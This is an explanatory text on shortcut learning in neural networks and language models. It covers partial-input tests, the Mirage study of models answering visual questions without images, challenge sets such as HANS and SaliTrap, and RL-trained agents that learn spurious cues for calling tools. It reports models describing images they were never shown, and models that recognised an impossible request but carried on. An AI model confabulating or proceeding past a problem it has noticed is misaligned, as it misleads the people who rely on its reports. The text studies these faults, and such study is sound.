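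"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" generated data from two hidden features and separately varied how predictive each was and how available, meaning how easily a model could extract it. Relying on the more available feature is sometimes optimal, so the study measured how much more a model relied on it than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little excess reliance. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias, which was larger in deeper networks. When a feature was available enough, networks preferred it to a more predictive one.

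The same thing happened when the two features were the colours of a circle and a square in an image. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does.

The linear result qualifies the invented example, in which the cue's lead was temporary. It is consistent with the work of Nagarajan and colleagues, who studied tasks where the best rule does not use the cue, so any reliance on it is excessive. Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in trained models and finds that a cue becomes more available as its correlation with the label increases.

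### Agents that learn a cue for using a tool

Recent language models also learn shortcuts through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue, such as a line that looked like a web index's source label, to either all the factual questions or all the mathematics problems.

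They then added the same cue to mathematics problems, where a web search is no help. On a set of school-level problems, the share of searches rose from 0.9 per cent without the web-index cue to 40.1 per cent with it. Accuracy was 84.4 per cent without the cue and 83.0 per cent with it, so scoring only the answers would hardly have revealed the rise in searches.

Pairing the mathematics problems in training with cues that suggested programming, such as a code notebook header, had no comparable effect. When the cue was present, the agents' use of Python on factual questions rose by at most 5.2 points, about as much as for agents trained without the cue. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents had learned. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, but accuracy on mathematics barely moved, so the agents had not learned when to run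 code and had no successful habit to connect with the cue.

The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers put the programming cues on factual questions, which the agents did learn to answer, searches on mathematics problems rose by no more than 3.5 points. The evidence for both explanations is limited because the study used one model and one training run per condition, and the two tasks differ in more than how well the agents learned them. Penalizing tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the cue-driven searches.

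Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, found a similar effect in models that write out their reasoning about an image before rating its quality. They added text during training and controlled how closely it correlated with human ratings. When the two were correlated, the models learned to predict the ratings from the text, even if the text had nothing to do with image quality. Models trained with the same text but without the correlation were unaffected.

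### When more data removes a shortcut

More data helps if it includes enough cases in which the cue and the intended rule disagree. Yang and colleagues used a cue that told the agent how to format its answer, and varied the share of cued training examples that called for a search. When that share was 100, 90 and 80 per cent, the cue raised searches on the harder mathematics problems by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points, respectively. At 70 per cent and below, the increase was at most 2.1 points. The threshold may differ with other cues and longer training.

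More data of the same kind is much less effective. It contains more exceptions, but in the same proportion, and the cue keeps its early advantage. This is why Steging's networks learned more about distance from 2,400 well-chosen benefit cases than from 50,000 ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues report that very large image datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Adding annotators can help if their habits differ and cancel out, as Gardner and colleagues explain, but not if they share a stereotype or follow the same suggestive instructions.

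Using larger models does not reliably fix the problem either. In Hermann's experiments, greater depth increased the bias. D'Amour and colleagues compared two image classifiers and found that the larger one was more robust, but it had also been trained on far more photographs, so the two results are compatible.

Removing the correlation may not prevent harm. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group's cases are more complex for the model than another's.

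## Removing part of the input

Some spurious cues are in one part of the input. In an SNLI pair, the word "nobody" in the second sentence predicts a contradiction even without the first sentence. A partial-input test checks for such cues by withholding a part of the input that the task requires. If a model still answers well, the remaining part must contain something that predicts the label.

### The procedure

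Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the test into four steps.

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Delete the rest from every training case and every test case.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training cases.
4. Score it on the reduced test cases.

The tester compares accuracy on the partial input with chance, which is the score from guessing or always giving the most common label, and with the accuracy of a model that receives the whole input. Accuracy well above chance shows that the remaining part contains a cue to the label. The gap between the partial-input and full-input scores roughly indicates how much the missing part contributes.

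With a large language model, the tester can leave part of the input out of the prompt instead of training a new model. This changes what the test can find, because a prompted model can use only what it has already learned and any examples in the prompt, while a newly trained model can pick up patterns peculiar to one dataset.

### Hypotheses without premises

The method became well known through natural language inference, the task for which SNLI was built. Each example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the task is to judge how they are related. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". Nobody can properly judge this relation from the hypothesis alone.

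In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. It used only words and word pairs. On SNLI it scored 67.0 per cent, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3 per cent. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, it scored 53.9 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for the most common label.

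In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets, giving it only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. On six datasets, it was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6 per cent, six points above the best published model that used both sentences.

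On the other four datasets the network did no better than always guessing the most common label, but this does not show that those datasets require the premise. One of the four tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to. Its hypotheses repeat the whole premise with the pronoun replaced, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A competent reader could judge that sentence without seeing the premise, so the network scored 50 per cent because of its own weakness.

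Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar cues.

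Gururangan and colleagues also used their fastText classifier to divide the SNLI test set into "easy" cases, which it had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" cases, which it had not. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, received both sentences and scored 93.4 per cent on the easy cases and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. However, a model that always agreed with fastText would have scored zero on the hard cases, so DIIN must also have been using something else.

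They advise against simply deleting the easy cases from the training data. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them.

### Options without questions

Multiple-choice tests can be checked in a similar way, by showing the model the options but not the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 had the highest score, 58.5 per cent on HellaSWAG, which has four options per item. People wrote HellaSWAG's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer.

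To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers showed them each question with four blank options, or with the correct answer repeated four times. Only a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer could do well on these versions. Scores barely rose above the baseline.

Some of the successes came from guessing the missing question. LLaMA-2 was asked to write a question to fit the options and then answer it. Among 43 science items where it picked the right answer and its question made sense, 42 per cent of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

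Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, all of which beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone. The researchers read samples of the models' written reasoning and found crude tricks alongside recalled facts and attempts to reconstruct the question. The options for one item, about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. The trick stopped working when the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove".

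They argue that success on partial input is not always a flaw, because working out a missing question takes knowledge that the test is meant to measure. This is a fair point about the model's abilities, but it gives less reason to trust the benchmark, since a model that answers the question it expects will go wrong when the real one is unusual.

### The Mirage study

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and developers test their vision with questions about pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without the pictures on six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. The prompts stayed the same and still referred to an image or video.

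The researchers divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and called the result its mirage score. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones towards the top. The models often described the missing images in detail, which also affects how far we can trust their written reasoning.

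Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data probably did not include the questions.

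This is strong evidence that many ReXVQA answers can be predicted from the text alone. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models or the radiologists, because the small model was trained on 100,000 answers from the same benchmark, while a radiologist has no reason to learn which option a question writer tends to make correct.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image is present draws on patterns it does not use when told to guess. They tested this on one model and did not identify the mechanism. Benchmark makers commonly look for questions answerable from text by asking a model to guess, so they may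 miss some of these questions.

Marcus endorsed the study and called it "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. A more technical follow-up, *Mirage Probes* (2026), proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. One comes from cues in the text, and the other comes from the model's internal representations when an image is present. Cleaning up the questions would help only with the first kind, but *Mirage Probes* leaves a causal test of the distinction to later work.

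### Subtracting chance

Correct guesses raise a model's mirage score. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so guessing at random scores 50 per cent. A model that scored 80 per cent with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5 per cent, even though it had got nothing useful from the text.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance score c from both accuracies:

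corrected share = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

The correction can make a large difference. Without images, a small model kept 83 per cent of its accuracy on the BLINK benchmark and 85 per cent on the multiple-choice part of the MathVerse benchmark. After correction, these shares fell to 27 and 66 per cent.

The same correction can be made for three benchmarks in the Mirage study, because Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three models answered correctly without images. They list five options for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), and four for MMMU-Pro. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, taking chance as 20 per cent for five options and 25 per cent for four.

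| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Uncorrected share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
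| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The average share falls from 63 to 47 per cent. Every model still does much better than chance without the images, so the main finding holds, but the effect is smaller than in the published ratios.

The table also conflicts with Asadi and colleagues' claim that, in every combination of model and benchmark they tested, the model scored more without images than it gained from them. By the table's counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1 per cent on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it also gained slightly more from the images than it had scored without them. The counts may come from a separate run.

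### What the filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for existing benchmarks. Each model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images, and the filter deletes every question that at least one model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. With the three models in the table, the filter deleted 77.0 per cent of MicroVQA, 74.3 per cent of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3 per cent of MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

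Much of this deletion could be luck. Suppose that the text contains no clues at all and that three models guess independently among five options. A question survives only if all three guess wrong, so the filter deletes

1 − (4/5)³ = 48.8 per cent

of the questions. With four options, it deletes 57.8 per cent. Adding more models would delete more questions, even if every question required its image.

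If only some questions give their answers away, the models should tend to succeed on the same ones. They showed little of this tendency on MicroVQA, where the filter kept 23 per cent of the questions. It would have kept 21 per cent (0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679) if the models' successes had been independent of one another. The tendency was clearer on the other two benchmarks, where the filter kept 8 and 10 percentage points more than the same calculation predicts.

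The drop to 15.4 per cent is also hard to interpret, because random guessing among five options would give 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of the 240 remaining questions right, while a guesser would get 48 on average. A guesser would do that badly about once in 20 attempts, so the shortfall could be chance. But the filter also lowers scores, because it keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image. The model is therefore wrong again whenever it repeats its earlier answer, and would score zero if it always did so.

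The filter also discards questions on which the image helped. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly, of which 37 survived the filter and 604 did not. Without images, it answered 456 correctly, all of them among the deleted questions. GPT-5.1 therefore got at least 604 − 456 = 148 of the deleted questions right with the image and wrong without it. The filter removed them because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image.

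Filtering can also raise the share of questions with faulty answer keys, because models tend to get these questions "wrong" with or without the image. If 3 per cent of the original MicroVQA answers were wrong, those 31 questions could make up as much as 13 per cent of the filtered set.

Asadi and colleagues recommend the filter for ranking the models included in it, and they warn against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures. Two of the three rankings changed, but only between models whose filtered scores were about two points apart or less, which is within sampling error. They do not claim that models never use images. On MMMU-Pro, the three models still scored between 67.1 and 72.8 per cent after filtering, which would be very hard to do without the pictures.

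Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, also point out that any method based only on models' answers depends on which models the tester picks. They combine these answers with an estimate of how much information the picture and the text of each question carry about the answer. In one of their examples, the question is what colour a pavement is. The picture shows the answer, but "grey" is a good guess without it, so a correct answer does not show whether a model used the picture.

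### Benchmarks that need the image

On some newer benchmarks, models do much worse when part of the input is removed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent with the pictures and videos and 6.6 per cent without them. People scored 93.1 per cent. The model had to write its own answers, which makes lucky guesses much less likely than choosing from a list does. Without the pictures and videos, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers.

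Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found a similarly sharp drop in accuracy on questions about 540 images from public benchmarks. Six small open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the original questions correctly with the images and 5 to 9 per cent without. The researchers did not test the larger commercial models without images, which might do better.

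A benchmark's makers can also run this test while they write the questions. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did so for a set of 2,366 questions on Polish language and culture. They gave models each question without its image, and rewrote or dropped those the models could still answer. For multiple-choice items, they also showed models the image and the options without the question. If more than about 60 per cent of the answers were right, they reviewed the item and, where necessary, wrote more plausible wrong options or turned it into an open question.

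### Training without images

Withholding images during training shows how much of a model's improvement comes from seeing them. Ye and colleagues trained copies of a multimodal model with 3 billion parameters on geometry problems, rewarding correct answers. Some copies were trained with the real diagrams, and others with a written description, a plain grey picture or no picture. The researchers then gave every copy the same test with real diagrams. The untrained model scored 17.5 per cent.

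| Picture during training | Gain on the test, in points | Share of the gain from real diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% |
| Written description | 17.1 | 72% |
| None | 13.7 | 57% |
| Grey rectangle | 12.5 | 52% |

When given grey rectangles, a model with 7 billion parameters recovered 78 per cent of the gain. Learning to format answers correctly could account for part of such a gain, but the shares recovered were almost the same on problems where the untrained model had already given an answer the scoring program could read.

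The copies trained without diagrams still needed diagrams at test time. When Ye and colleagues removed them from the test, no version improved by more than 4.4 points. The models had become better at solving problems that come with a diagram, but more than half of that improvement did not depend on seeing diagrams in training. A higher benchmark score after training on images is therefore poor evidence that a model's vision has improved.

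The result was different when the task required the model to use the image. The researchers drew plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Training on these plots raised the larger model's accuracy from 42.5 to 74.0 per cent in 30 steps. Training for the same number of steps with grey rectangles in place of the plots produced almost none of that gain.

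### A high score does not show what the full model does

A partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given the whole input uses it. Similarly, a student who could pass a multiple-choice exam by spotting patterns in the options may still read the questions.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose cases that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise to change the right label and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, so the hypothesis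 follows.

A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same answer as before the edit and be wrong. RoBERTa, a language model trained on both sentences of the ordinary SNLI examples, was right on about 73 per cent of the 300 edited cases. It did worst, at 42 per cent, when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on part of the input is a warning sign, not proof, that a model ignores the rest.

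Their title is broader than their evidence, which comes from one model and two related datasets, and they acknowledge that cues sometimes misled the model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

### A low score does not show that the data are clean

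Feng and colleagues showed that removing part of the input can fail to reveal a trivial cue. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair of words determined the label. In this table, the rows show the premise's code word and the columns show the hypothesis's.

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
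| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a single code word gives no information about the label and doesn't help a model that is given only one sentence. A model given both sentences can still score 100 per cent by learning the nine combinations of code words, without using what the sentences mean.

They found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only version of the language model BERT scored 70.1 per cent. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6 per cent, a gain equal to about 15 per cent of the cases that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera", and the model correctly answered "contradiction". In similar training cases, children were smiling at cameras. A person could hardly judge from the noun alone whether the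 boy is crying.

Building a dataset to defeat partial-input models does not solve this. The makers of SWAG, a forerunner of HellaSWAG, chose wrong answers that fooled such models. Yet as Feng and colleagues point out, BERT, which saw the whole input, solved SWAG easily.

Removing a whole image also cannot show whether a model relies on a particular cue inside it. A model that recognises pneumonia from a hospital's markings on the scan will fail without the scan, and so will a model that relies on the appearance of the lungs. To detect reliance on the markings, a tester would have to cover the lungs and leave the markings visible.

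## Challenge sets in which the cue points to the wrong answer

A tester can also check whether a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's markings by leaving the whole scan visible and making the markings disagree with the lungs. For example, the tester could put the markings of a hospital with many pneumonia patients on scans of healthy lungs. A collection of such cases is a challenge set. Unlike a partial-input test, it shows what a model does when given all the information the task requires.

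### The procedure

1. Name the suspected cue, and write down the answer it would give in each case.
2. Build cases in which the intended rule gives a different answer.
3. Build control cases of the same kind in which the cue and the rule agree.
4. Score the model on the two groups separately, and compare the results with its score on a same-distribution test set.

With two possible answers, a model that follows the cue gets the control cases right and the conflicting cases wrong, while a model that guesses scores about 50 per cent on both. A score near zero on the conflicting cases is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near 50 per cent, which could come from guessing. Researchers build a challenge set to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue, and a single-condition test set to test whether it follows a known part of the intended rule.

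### Three shortcuts in sentence pairs

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, the best-known challenge set for natural language inference, to test whether models judge a pair of sentences by the words they share. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they named three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one before.

| Shortcut | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails |
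|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor"; "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced"; "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran"; "The artist slept" |

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. Of the 392,702 pairs in the training set, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. The rule is right 89 per cent of the time when it applies, and it fails on less than 0.1 per cent of the full set. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

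HANS has 10,000 pairs for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. BERT was the most accurate, with 84 per cent on the ordinary test.

| BERT's accuracy on HANS | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
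| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six scores in the separate columns show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. It did so in every case where the subject and object had changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The average of the six scores is 55 per cent, which by itself would look like guessing.

HANS is also harder for people. Crowd workers scored 76 per cent on a sample of it, compared with 92 per cent on MultiNLI in an earlier study. But they were about as accurate when the right answer was entailment (75 per cent) as when it was not (77 per cent), so general difficulty doesn't explain BERT's lopsided errors. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

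### An argument task and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task on which BERT did suspiciously well. Its best run scored 77 per cent, three points below the average for untrained people. In the task, a model receives a claim and a reason, and has to choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

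The word "not" was one of the cues. It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64 per cent of the items, and that statement was the right choice 61 per cent of the time. A program that followed "not" where it could and guessed elsewhere would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57 per cent.

This is well short of 77 per cent, so BERT must have used something else too. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are". When they trained BERT on the two statements without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71 per cent.

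They then added a second copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other statement the right choice. A model that uses only the two statements makes the same choice in both copies, so it is right in one and scores 50 per cent. The design therefore makes any cue in the statements useless, even one that nobody has identified. BERT's best run on the new test set scored 53 per cent.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The score on the balanced set is not enough to establish this, because a model confused by the negated claims would also score about 50 per cent. The conclusion is more convincing alongside BERT's score of 71 per cent without seeing the arguments. It applies to a model that was trained on only 1,210 examples and is tiny by the standards of 2026.

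### Behavioural checklists

Both of these studies began with a suspicion about a particular fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool that helps testers look for faults more systematically. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and writes up to three types of test for each.

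- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should count as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its score more positive.

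Templates produce many cases at once. A tester can write "I didn't love the food" with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun, and have software fill them in.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment-analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed on every sentence like the one about the plane, and Google's failed on 90.4 per cent of them. RoBERTa failed on only 7.2 per cent. Changing a place name altered the services' answers for 7.0 to 20.8 per cent of messages, depending on the service.

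Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data, because they compare two outputs of the same model. For the same reason, a program that called every message neutral would pass all of them, so the results are only useful alongside tests with known answers.

### New names, numbers and clauses in school mathematics

One suspected shortcut in language models is matching a test question to a similar one seen in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *GSM-Symbolic*, using GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They report that all 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

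In another version, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The researchers suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

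Later work has weakened both findings. With only 100 original problems, a score of 88 per cent has a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 3.2 percentage points,

so luck in the choice of problems could easily move it by six points. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88.0 to 82.1 per cent. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* adds that the new numbers could be larger. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. By the post's estimate, the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three sums correctly from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent, even if it always chose the right sums.

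In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that accounts for the tendency of versions of the same problem to be easy or hard together. Only eight models showed a significant change, and the size of the numbers accounted for half of these changes. Real drops could have gone undetected, especially with so few original problems, but the results do not support a general claim about language models.

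The remaining drops had different causes. One small model, phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so calculation errors probably caused the original drop. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

Some clauses meant to be irrelevant may change a problem's answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems because the original problems with added clauses were not public. The new clauses lowered scores by about as much as in 2024, but GPT-5.5 then checked them and classified only 117 as irrelevant. One rejected clause said that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes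 the total.

On the 117 approved problems, none of the three models' accuracy fell by more than two points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. A sample of this size could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent in the original study, so its smaller drop here cannot be due to progress since 2024. Ambiguous questions better explain the difference, although the original clauses may have differed from the new ones. The kiwi problem is a borderline case because a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but a reader may wonder why the problem mentions size if it doesn't matter.

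### Challenge sets for the models of 2026

Newer models still fail some challenge sets. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants all recommended walking. The short distance is a cue to walk, but walking is the wrong answer because of the unstated condition that the car has to be at the car wash.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 142 questions in which an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated condition. The 14 models they tested averaged 84.2 per cent overall, but 61.5 per cent on questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The average on every other kind of question was at least 81.7 per cent. On 19 scenarios written with strong, medium and weak cues, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 per cent as the cue weakened.

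Scores are much lower on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) surrounded each impossible request with numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8 per cent of cases. In another 13.5 per cent, it identified the problem but went ahead, which counts as a failure.

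Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to expose weaknesses, so these figures do not estimate how often the models make such mistakes in everyday use. They gave candidate requests to a strong model, kept only those it failed, and rewrote the ones it handled correctly to hide the problem better. They also found that models that had detected a problem but continued anyway could often supply the relevant common-sense fact when asked without the surrounding task, so in those cases the mistake did not come from missing knowledge.

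Independent researchers can also create a challenge set by writing similar questions without the original set's accidental patterns. CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and recent language models often score above 90 per cent on them. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could score 87 per cent using only superficial features of the text. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question used "increase" or "decrease" was enough to answer many of the questions. The program builds the same patterns into every set of questions it generates.

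Clarke and colleagues then tested several leading models on CounterBench, an independent set with a similar design. The models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, no better than chance. This fits the suspicion that they had learned CLadder's patterns, but the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench. The patterns it used therefore still worked there, so the language models must have been doing something different. The two sets also differ in what counts as a correct answer, which could have lowered the language models' scores.

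### What a drop can mean

A model can do worse on a challenge set for at least four reasons, each of which suggests a different check.

| Explanation | What a tester would expect to see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Errors match the cue's answer, and control cases remain easy | BERT on HANS |
| Harder items | People also do worse, or accuracy recovers when the extra difficulty is removed | phi-2 with larger numbers |
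| Flawed test | Careful readers dispute the expected answers | Reclassified baskets |
| Gap in training data | The model improves after training on a few similar cases | Neutral sentences in CheckList |

In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, BERT failed on 94.6 per cent of a set of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". Its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it had not been trained to give a neutral answer.

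In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) propose a way to investigate gaps in the training data. The tester continues training the model on a small part of the challenge set. Training stops when accuracy on held-out data from the original dataset has not improved for five passes through these examples. The tester then scores the model on the original test set and the rest of the challenge set.

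If the model now does well on both the original test and the challenge set, the original training data probably lacked variety, and this kind of model can learn the task. If it still fails the challenge set, the weakness probably lies in the model itself. If it gets worse on the original test, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because they have different proportions of each label or because one contains cues that the other lacks.

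McCoy and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8 per cent of its size, and trained BERT again. The retrained model scored 100 per cent on all six parts of HANS, and its score on the ordinary test rose from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. The original failure therefore came mainly from the data. The first model could still have been using a shortcut, since models often learn shortcuts because of gaps in the data.

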